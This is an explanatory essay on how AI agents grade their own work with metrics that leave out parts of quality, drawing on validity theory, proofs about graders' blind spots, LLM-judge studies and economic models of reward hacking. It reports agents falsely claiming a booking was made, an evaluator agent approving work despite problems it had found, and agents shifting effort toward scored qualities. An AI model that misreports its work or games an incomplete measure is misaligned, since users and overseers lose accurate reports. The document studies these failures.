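# When AI agents grade their own work on metrics that leave out dimensions of quality

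## What it means for a quality measure to leave something out

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The agent is often the first to check its own work. It runs tests, goes through a checklist or rereads the result, then reports whether the job is done. This report can be right about everything the agent checked and still mislead, because the agent checked only part of what the user wanted. People who design exams and job assessments have known about this problem since at least 1950. Their field, validity theory, studies what conclusions a score supports.

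Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a module that reads suppliers' spreadsheets into its database. The company provides forty sample files, along with the database rows that each file should produce. The agent writes the module, runs the forty tests and accurately reports that they all passed. But the tests check only the rows the module produces, not how its code is organized or how easy it is to change. The module is a single function of 900 lines, which repeats the column names in eleven places and parses dates in three different ways. When a supplier adds a column, someone will need days to make a change that should take an hour.

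This hypothetical case has real counterparts. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of functions in real software projects and had four AI models rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the tests for the original behaviour. Each model then attempted a follow-on task twice, starting once from its own rewrite and once from the human original. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the model solved fewer follow-on tasks when it built on its own code. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points. Each combination had only one run per task, and one benchmark contributed only 16 shared tasks, so the individual gaps are uncertain, though most are in the same direction.

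The company wants a module that is good in every respect that matters to the people who will use and maintain it. Psychologists call such a target a *construct*. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that a tester must consider constructs whenever no available measure fully defines the quality in question. Hunger is one of their examples. An experimenter can count the hours since an animal last ate, but if "hunger" means the body's need for food, that count leaves out the energy the animal has burned.

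A construct usually has several *dimensions*, which are ways work can get better or worse while the others stay fixed. The international standard on software product quality (ISO/IEC, 2023) has nine top-level characteristics, including functional suitability (which covers giving accurate results) and maintainability. arc42, a reference site for software architects, defines maintainability as the capability of a product "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency".

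A *metric* is any rule that turns work into a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sorts metrics into code-based, model-based and human graders. The forty tests are code-based. A model-based grader, or *LLM judge*, is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A *self-grade* is an agent's verdict, score or stated confidence about its own work, or about work by a copy of the same model. The guide warns that an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when there is no reservation in the database. The import agent's self-grade has a different problem, since the rows really are in the database.

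### Messick's two threats to validity

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two major threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, which became the standard name for leaving something out, the assessment is too narrow and omits important dimensions of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, it is too broad, and scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Stringer (2009), in *Assessment expertise project*, puts it more plainly: a test may fail to measure everything it should, or it may measure things it should not. The distinction predates Messick's terms. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, calls the two problems criterion deficiency and criterion contamination, terms adapted from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor on measures of job performance. Messick wrote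 mainly about people taking tests but used "score" to cover the quality of products too, so the theory also applies to a grade on a piece of code.

Irrelevant variance can push a score down or up. Messick calls it *irrelevant difficulty* when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that weak readers who know the subject do badly. Agents can face the same problem, as in tasks Anthropic describes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular place, so a correct script saved elsewhere would fail. *Irrelevant easiness* arises when the format of a question gives away the answer, or when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. For AI-assisted work, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that superficial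 fluency and verbosity can raise a score without any gain in the skill being measured.

Messick wrote that "both threats are operative in all assessments," so every metric leaves something out. The useful question is which dimensions it leaves out and whether they matter for the intended use of the score. A company that adds a line on code structure to its forty tests has closed one gap, but the module may still be slow or insecure.

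### A worked example

Let the quality of a module be the sum of its function and its maintainability, each out of ten. Let the metric be function plus a bonus for length, such as a judge with a taste for long answers might award:

quality = function + maintainability

score = function + length bonus

| Work | Function | Maintainability | Length bonus | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
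| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 |

A and B, the import module, get the same score even though A is six points better, which is underrepresentation. A and C are equally good, but C scores two points higher, which is irrelevant variance. The metric correctly ranks C above B, but C's two-point lead comes from its length, not its better maintainability. If B were padded to C's length, its score would rise to 10 and it would beat A, a far better module.

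The two faults differ in how easy they are to find. Because the length bonus is part of the score, an auditor who compares modules that do the same thing will find that the longer ones score higher. The auditor can then confirm that length is the cause by padding one module and grading it again. This doesn't require measuring maintainability or having a theory of good code. Stringer notes that a statistical analysis of the scores may be what first draws attention to irrelevant variance.

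The formula for the score does not include maintainability. If B's maintainability rose from 2 to 8, or fell to 0, its score would still be 8. Any set of scores is compatible with any set of maintainability values, so no analysis of the scores alone can recover maintainability. Someone has to assess it another way, such as by reading the code or trying to change it.

In practice, if messy modules also tend to fail more tests, test scores indirectly carry some information about messiness. But they don't reflect the part of maintainability that varies independently of everything they measure. Modules that pass every test all get the same score, so the score can't show any differences in maintainability among them.

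### What a missing dimension is not

Suppose a supplier sends a file with an empty date column and the import module crashes, because none of the forty samples had one. The metric covered function but had too few cases. Messick would also treat this as a problem of how well an assessment represents its construct, so textbooks do not always separate it from a missing dimension. But the two problems need different fixes. One more test of the same kind can expose the crash, while the 900-line function would still get full marks after a million more.

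Broken code can easily be mistaken for code that is hard to maintain. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran each later task both from the developers' code and from the agent's own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes, but two-thirds of those starting points already failed tests for earlier tasks, which the agents had never seen. Where the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared: agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better. Most of the original gap came from broken function that the agents' own checks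 had missed.

The result also casts doubt on the gap that Patel and colleagues measured. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain why their models did worse on agent-written code. Differences in input validation and error handling were the clearest predictors. Patel and colleagues count these as differences in maintainability, but they could just as well be differences in function that the tests did not cover.

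Unreliable scoring is a separate problem. A score is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when the tasks, the occasion or the scorer change. Suppose the metric above had random error, so that A got 7 on one day and 9 on another. If A and B were each graded a hundred times, both averages would settle close to 8. Repetition would average out the noise, but the metric would still miss the six-point difference in quality. The forty tests have no such noise because they return the same verdict every time. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that when a single deterministic rule does the scoring, there is no second rater, so agreement between raters is undefined. Three of the four agent benchmarks that Caban examined for this are scored that way.

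Agreement between judges can also give false reassurance. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge that was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted. It instead counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent was penalized for reporting a teammate's mistake. The labels of three capable judges, scored in the same way, reproduced the error. Better judges would not have helped, because the fault was in the question they were asked. More cases would not have averaged the error out, because it biased the comparison the study was trying to make.

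Finally, a missing dimension is different from a false report of a known failure. Anthropic gives an example in a March 2026 account of building software with one agent that writes the code and another that evaluates it. In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then decided they were no big deal and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs, which is the too-few-cases problem again. In the approvals, though, nothing was missing from the assessment. The log recorded the problems but the verdict didn't reflect them, and the engineer found the mismatch by reading the log.

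### Unable to judge, or not asked to

Suppose the import agent's log and report both contain nothing about structure. The agent may be unable to tell A from B, so that if it were shown the two modules and asked which would be easier to change, it would do no better than chance. Or it may be able to tell them apart, and have graded on test results because the task called for them.

A metric's limits and an agent's limits need not coincide. A and B are a *blind spot* of the forty tests, meaning a pair of works that differ in quality and that a grader cannot tell apart. The agent that ran those tests may have no such blind spot. (Where it does have one, it is no use asking for a list of them: a grader provably cannot report its own.)

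Adding maintainability to the rubric may be enough if the agent can judge it. An agent that can't judge it will still give a score, but the score will be uninformative. It might give both A and B a seven, for example. This is arguably worse than leaving maintainability out of the rubric, because people stop checking for it once the rubric appears to cover it.

Anthropic's account gives some reason to think that many neglected qualities can be judged. Agents asked to evaluate their own web designs praised them confidently even when they were plainly mediocre. The question "Is this design beautiful?" was hard to answer consistently, so the engineer replaced it with four written criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality). The engineer gave extra weight to the two where the model was weak and calibrated a separate evaluator on examples with detailed scores, and the designs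 then improved. For full applications, the criteria included code quality, and work that scored below a threshold failed outright.

This is one engineer's experience, with no control group, and it has another possible explanation. The scored examples may have enabled the evaluator to make distinctions it could not make before. The agent that produced the designs also received the criteria, and its first attempts were better than usual before it got any feedback, so some of the gain did not come from grading. Determining whether the evaluator leaves a quality out of its score or cannot detect differences in it requires an experiment that changes only that quality and checks how the grade responds.

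### Where the construct ends

So far maintainability has counted as part of quality by stipulation in the example. Messick recognized how much depends on such a stipulation, and conceded that what counts as irrelevant variance is "a tricky and contentious issue". If a test is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, skill at explaining mathematics may well be a contaminant. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had set its standards around a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes explaining mathematics, so a test of that construct needs to reward the skill.

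Calling a dimension missing therefore depends on a judgment about what the work is for. If the company will use the import module for one migration and then delete it, A and B are equally good, and the forty tests leave out nothing that matters. ISO/IEC ties its quality characteristics to stakeholders' goals. Anthropic similarly says that what makes a research report "comprehensive" differs between a market scan and a scientific report.

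Maintainability is currently an awkward case because its definition refers to the intended maintainers, who are changing. arc42 quotes a remark by Kazman and colleagues that the measure may depend on who does the maintenance. If other agents will do it, tidy code might no longer matter. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of code repositories with the same behaviour, one cleaner and one messier, and ran the coding agent Claude Code on 33 tasks, for 660 runs in all. It passed the hidden tests equally often on the cleaner and messier code. On the cleaner code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser that defined "clean" in the study. The unchanged pass rate is therefore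 the more persuasive finding, since it does little to promote the product.

Together with Pan and colleagues' finding that agent-written code that passes its tests does not measurably hinder later agents, this suggests that maintainability matters less when agents maintain the code. It would still be rash to leave maintainability out of a quality measure. The projects Pan and colleagues studied were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and each sequence ended after three tasks. Neither they nor Trivedi and Schmitt had people maintain the code, and a company that expects its own programmers to work on the import module next year learns little from how an agent would cope with it.

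Messick, Cronbach and Meehl all distinguish a score from the construct it is meant to measure. If quality were whatever the metric measures, nothing could ever be missing. The import case shows why the distinction matters. The company wanted a module it could rely on and took the forty passes as evidence of one. A practical test is to show users two pieces of work with the same score and ask whether they would pay to have one instead of the other. If they would, the metric has left out something they count as quality.

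People who build metrics often do not define what they intend to measure. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review by Bean and colleagues found that more than half of the AI benchmarks it covered had a contested definition of the concept they were supposed to measure, or none. A critic who says that such a benchmark omits a dimension of quality must also define the concept, and should say whose use of the work that definition describes.

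## Proofs about what a grader can notice

The forty tests give the tidy module and the 900-line one the same score, so no analysis of those scores can tell the modules apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a general theory around facts of this kind, covering any grader, whether a test suite, a language model or a person. The proofs that matter here take only a line or two each, but working out which graders they apply to is harder.

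### Classes of work that look the same

Mahran splits grading into two steps. First the grader forms a *percept*, which is everything about the input that can affect what the grader does next. Then it turns the percept into an output, such as a score or a written report. Inputs with the same percept belong to the same class. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form a *partition* of the inputs.

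With the forty tests, the percept of a module is a list of forty passes and failures. All modules that pass every test are in the same class, even if they differ in other ways.

The theory assumes that the grader's output depends on the input only through the percept. Mahran's Lemma 4, that anything the grader computes is constant within a class, follows from this assumption. Let P(s) be the percept of an input s, and let f be anything the grader computes, so that f(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g. If s and t are in the same class, then P(s) = P(t), so f(s) = f(t).

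The lemma holds for every rule g, so a cleverer rule doesn't help. In one of Mahran's examples, a judge grades worked solutions that each have a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes twenty kinds of solution. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer sorts them into ten classes, each containing one kind with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. Even a rubric with a hundred criteria produces at most ten classes if every criterion concerns the final answer.

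Some graders are random and may give the same module a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow. Mahran treats the random seed as part of the input, so the lemma holds when the seed is fixed. If the seed varies, two modules in the same class can get different scores, but only because the seeds differ.

Corollary 14 gives the sense in which a grader cannot report its own blind spots. Suppose a grader cannot tell the two modules apart, and someone shows it each in turn and asks what it might have missed. Its self-report is also an output, so by Lemma 4 it gives the same answer both times, and that answer cannot indicate that the modules differ.

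The corollary still allows an agent to learn from others that it cannot judge some dimension of quality. People who cannot tell red from green will not discover this by looking at coloured objects one at a time, but they can learn it from others who sort the objects differently. Likewise, an agent can say that it is a poor judge of maintainability if someone has told it so or its training text contained the fact, but it will say the same thing whichever module it is looking at. It also cannot check a better grader's verdict. If a maintainer gives ratings of 8 and 2 to two modules that the agent cannot tell apart, the agent learns that the maintainer separates them, but not whether the ratings are the right way round.

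### When another grader helps

Several graders together separate two works if at least one of them does. Mahran calls the resulting partition the *join*. By Proposition 21, the join criterion, adding a grader makes the join finer exactly when the new grader separates a pair that no existing grader separates. This follows almost directly from the definition, because separating such a pair lets the group tell it apart for the first time, while separating only pairs that were already separate leaves the join unchanged.

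Suppose the company has four versions of the import module. It runs the original forty tests, then a second suite built from forty new sample files. Finally, it asks a maintainer to judge only how easy each version would be to change.

| Version | First suite | Second suite | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, easy to change | pass | pass | good |
| Works, hard to change | pass | pass | poor |
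| Broken, easy to change | fail | fail | good |
| Broken, hard to change | fail | fail | poor |

The first suite sorts the four versions into two classes, working and broken. The second suite sorts them the same way, so the join still has two classes, and more suites with these results would add nothing. The maintainer splits both classes, so adding the maintainer's grades to the join separates all four versions. These grades help because they divide the versions differently. The maintainer is not a sharper grader than the tests overall, since a working version and a broken one both received the grade "good".

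The company can lose this gain by adding the verdicts together. If it gives one point for passing the tests and one for a good verdict from the maintainer, the working version that is hard to change and the broken version that is easy to change both score 1. To keep the distinction, the company has to report both verdicts.

A new grader can also satisfy the criterion without being useful, because separating a pair is necessary for grading it correctly but not sufficient. For example, a grader that measures only the length of the code would separate many pairs that the tests score the same, but most of those differences would not matter to anyone.

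The criterion has precedents. Mahran points to a 1993 method for shrinking test suites, which drops a test when the remaining tests already cover everything it covers. For language models it bears on a common remedy for an unreliable judge, which is to add more judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

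effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges, the result is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Two other studies found similar dependence among judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members.

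These studies measured shared errors, which are only indirect evidence of shared classes, because two judges may both notice a difference and misjudge it in the same way. Voting can also average out random mistakes, a benefit that the join criterion ignores. Even so, a unanimous panel is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Similarly, varying the direction of searches for unlisted criteria uncovers more than increasing their volume does.

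### A model that can copy its input

Applied strictly, Corollary 14 has almost no implications for a language model that is given the code. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different internal states. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to the probabilities a model assigns to its next word. There are exceptions, such as models whose weights have been rounded to save memory, but the overall conclusion still holds.

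Mahran reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. A system that can copy its input word for word must distinguish that input from every other. The theory counts every route from input to output as perception, including copying, so such a system puts each input in its own class. The corollary applies only to pairs of inputs in the same class, and this system has no such pairs.

An agent that can reproduce 900 lines of code exactly may still be unable to judge how hard they would be to change. Mahran accepts this, and treats the ability to tell two inputs apart as necessary but not sufficient for judging them correctly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a model can identify the more maintainable of two modules.

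The lemma has much more force when applied to the metric. If a grade depends only on certain features, all works that share those features get the same grade, whatever produces it. If the import agent bases its self-grade on the test log alone, both modules get the same self-grade, even if the agent has read every line of each. An agent that optimises such a grade gains nothing by keeping the code maintainable. The proof shows that the grade can't reflect differences in other features, but it doesn't show whether the agent notices them.

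The proof also leaves open how well a grade predicts the missing quality on average. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.075 between correctness and a composite quality score across 340 records of model-written C# code, even though correctness was one of the composite's five components. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found a closer connection, with code that passed its tests tending to be longer and models that passed more tests often writing more complex code. Neither result gives much reason to use a test score as a proxy for maintainability. But both papers relied on automatic measures of the code, and neither had anyone change the code to see how hard that was.

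The definition of "the agent" also matters. Mahran allows a study to define it as the bare model or as the whole deployed system, including its prompt template and tools. If a checking system receives only the test log, the two modules are the same input to it, and Corollary 14 applies in full, however finely the underlying model distinguishes prompts. If the company lets the agent open the source files, or retrieve earlier modules and how long each took to change, it has a different system, one that can tell the modules apart. The bare model is unchanged, because a file or a search result is just more input to it. A claim that an agent cannot detect poor maintainability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent can open, run and look up.

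### Two works side by side

Corollary 14 concerns works that a grader sees separately. It still applies if the grader scores two modules separately and subtracts, because equal scores always differ by zero. But two modules in one prompt make a third input, and Mahran notes that the grader's classes for the single modules do not constrain what it does with the pair. A grader that reads both together may therefore notice a difference that its separate scores do not show.

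In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared separate and side-by-side grading on 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with GPT-5 as the judge. When the judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw both responses and could answer A, B or tie, it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the dataset's reference labels favoured one response. Side by side, the judge chose the favoured response in 78.5% of these pairs, where guessing would have given about half, so it could tell apart many responses that it had scored equally.

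Comparing responses directly does not always work better than scoring them separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two small, older models whose separate scores for two responses differed on average by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when asked to choose, but on many questions the winner changed from run to run. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found neither method consistently better. Many of the models it tested gave every item the same score when scoring separately, but when the scores varied, separate scoring could work better than direct comparison. For coherence, one model's agreement with the reference labels was 0.353 with separate scoring and 0.245 with direct comparison, where 0 is chance.

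Forcing a grader to choose between two works can therefore reveal a real distinction or produce an arbitrary preference. Repeating the question with the works in the opposite order helps to tell which has happened, because an arbitrary preference is less likely to stay the same. An agent grading its own work also needs something to compare it with. The import agent could write a second version of the module and ask which would be easier to change, but the comparison won't reveal messiness that both versions share.

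### Naming a quality without detecting it

An agent that can explain maintainability may still be unable to recognise it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when the models had to judge whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

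*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, cites a benchmark on which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. For Java, a conventional readability formula did slightly better, at 0.31. People often disagree about readability, which limits how high any such correlation can go, but the Python scores had almost no relationship to the human ratings.

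An agent can also have the opposite problem and fail to list something it would recognise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models judge whether an item belongs to a set much better than they write out the set. Models that were fairly good at judging whether programs were correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19 to 42% of correct solutions. In another experiment, models reviewed answer keys with planted errors and detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a missing item, a reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

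Chen and colleagues ran their main tests without letting the models reason first. Letting them reason closed the gap when a short rule defined the set, but did not reliably repair the test suites. "Good code" has no short rule, so an agent that writes its own rubric may well leave out maintainability, even if it could judge maintainability when asked. This is an extrapolation, since the missing items in the study were members of a set, not criteria in a rubric.

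### Agreement as a sign of improvement

Now suppose the import agent can judge maintainability. It concludes that the module is ready, but when it assesses its own work, it finds that conclusion poorly supported. A developer might make the agent withdraw any conclusion it rejects in self-assessment, or train it until its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that either approach can make an agent worse. In philosophy, *epistemic akrasia* means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

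Agolli imagines 1,000 cases in which an agent reaches a conclusion and a reliable evaluator then warns that the reasoning was probably defective. The warning is right in 900 cases. The agent has an internal signal of sound reasoning, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. Its self-assessment has no access to the signal and relies on a separate cue, such as a fallible check of one step.

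| What is present | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and cue | 38 | 1 |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 |
| Cue only | 2 | 19 |
| Neither | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when the cue is present, and it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But it would overrule the agent only in the 101 cases with the signal and no cue, and in 57 of those the agent's reasoning was sound. If keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping a defective one loses one, the agent scores 50 by following its signal. If the self-assessment can overrule the agent, the score falls to 37. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a self-assessment is reliable when it disagrees with the agent, and only those disagreements can change the outcome.

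The numbers are invented, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that any current system works this way, but the numbers prove that the situation is possible.

Agolli's argument about agreement requires even fewer assumptions. The example uses two populations of 1,000 warned cases, each with 100 sound conclusions. In both, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects everything. Of the 140, 95 are sound in the first population and 45 in the second. If the agent drops all 140, its score falls from 50 to 0 in the first population and rises from −50 to 0 in the second. If the self-assessment instead learns to approve whatever the agent keeps, its correct verdicts rise from 900 to 950 in the first and fall from 900 to 850 in the second. All four changes bring the agent and its self-assessment into perfect agreement, though two are improvements and two are degradations.

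This is Lemma 4 again, with populations in place of modules. Any measure that uses only the agent's decisions and the self-assessment's verdicts has the same value for both populations, so it cannot show which change would help. The join criterion also has a counterpart in Agolli's observation that a self-assessment which always agrees with the agent adds no information, just as the second test suite added none to the first.

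Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should trigger scrutiny of the agent's conclusion without automatically forcing the agent to withdraw it. Before developers let the self-assessment overrule the conclusion, they need evidence that this improves results when the two disagree. For the import agent, that means taking modules the agent called ready despite a negative self-assessment and having someone try to add a column.

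## Models of optimising an incomplete measure

There is reason to expect maintainability to get worse when a grade leaves it out, because effort is limited and a reward for one part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Economists first worked this out for human employees. If rewards didn't shift effort in this way, the import agent might write equally tidy code whether or not anyone measured tidiness, even though the grade couldn't show a change in maintainability.

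### Bonuses for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardized tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Factory piece rates raise the same worry, because counting items is easy and judging their quality is hard.

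In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The right bonus depends on how the tasks interact. In the terms of *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places this work in the AI literature, two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers it. If the first task is measured without error and the second cannot be measured at all, the best bonus rate for the first is:

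bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the second task's own marginal cost rises. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, so the bonus should be smaller than the measured task alone would justify, and may be negative. If they are complements, the bonus should be larger.

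In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would make the builder focus only on punctuality, so a fixed wage is best. This assumes that the builder will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Another solution is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

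Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that incentives generally fall short of the ideal when pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, even if the worker does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

### How a proxy uses up what it omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a similar model for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and an AI system optimises a *proxy*, an objective that refers to only J of them. Every attribute uses up a limited resource and has a minimum value.

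By their Theorem 1, if the optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. The values below are illustrative, but satisfy that constraint:

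| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Actual quality improves during the first half of the optimisation, so someone who checked only then would conclude that the proxy works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in quality for every pair of attributes the proxy could include.

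Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. For every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the table it can't fall below zero, so the damage is limited. The damage from messy code is often limited too, because the company can pay to replace the import module, but a security hole could cost far more than the module is worth.

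### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to update the proxy as the work proceeds. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value of a small increase divided by the resource it uses. The person puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, lets the system optimise them for a while, then chooses again. Each round raises total value if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

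In the example, each attribute's sensitivity is one divided by twice its value, so revenue and engagement are the right pair to start with. When all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state in this example, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop. But if the system can waste resources, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

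A second remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Updating the proxy has a similar weakness, because the person must know all the attributes to compare their sensitivities. Updating can help a company that can measure only a few attributes at a time, but not one that has never thought of maintainability.

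### Effort allocation in AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI agents. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score was for. Their model has five axioms:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
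4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. When an agent has several tools, some pairs of tools create extra dimensions, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other.

The agent acts as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's value to the user and r is its weight in the reward. λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the user's goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

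Under Proposition 1, unscored qualities get less effort than would be best for the user, unless the best amount is zero, so total value is lower than it could be. An unscored quality keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every scored quality keeps more. Because the budget is fixed, effort moves from the unscored qualities to the scored ones.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, so w is 1 for both. Each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the effort budget is 100. Only the first is scored, with r = 1, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for the first quality and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the second. The agent does best when one more unit of effort would be worth the same on either quality. With square roots, this means dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, a ratio of 1 to 0.04.

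| | Effort on first | Effort on second | First quality | Second quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Agent's choice | 96.2 | 3.8 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.77 |

If the agent moves from the first row to the second, the scored quality rises by 39% but total value falls by 17%. A self-grade that covers only the scored quality would show substantial progress, and it would be accurate about that quality.

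Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, the effective weight divided by the true weight, which developers could estimate before releasing an agent. In the example it is 1 for the first quality and 0.2 for the second. The agent's effort depends on how the indices compare with each other, and the quality with the lowest index gets too little. Wang and Huang instead compare each index with 1, saying that a scored quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. That can't be right, because the first quality's index is exactly 1 and its effort nearly doubles. If r were 0.9, the index would be 0.92 and the agent would still spend about 95 units on it.

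### Coverage as tools multiply

In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang count at least one quality dimension for each tool an agent has and one for each pair of tools that interact. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools give 19 dimensions, 100 tools give 1,090 and 1,000 tools give 100,900. A developer who can check two dimensions per tool covers all of them with 10 tools, 18% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. In general, coverage tends to zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

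The result depends on a fixed fraction of tool pairs interacting. If each new tool interacted with only three or four others, the number of dimensions would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and the developer could keep up. The proposition also doesn't weight dimensions by how much they matter.

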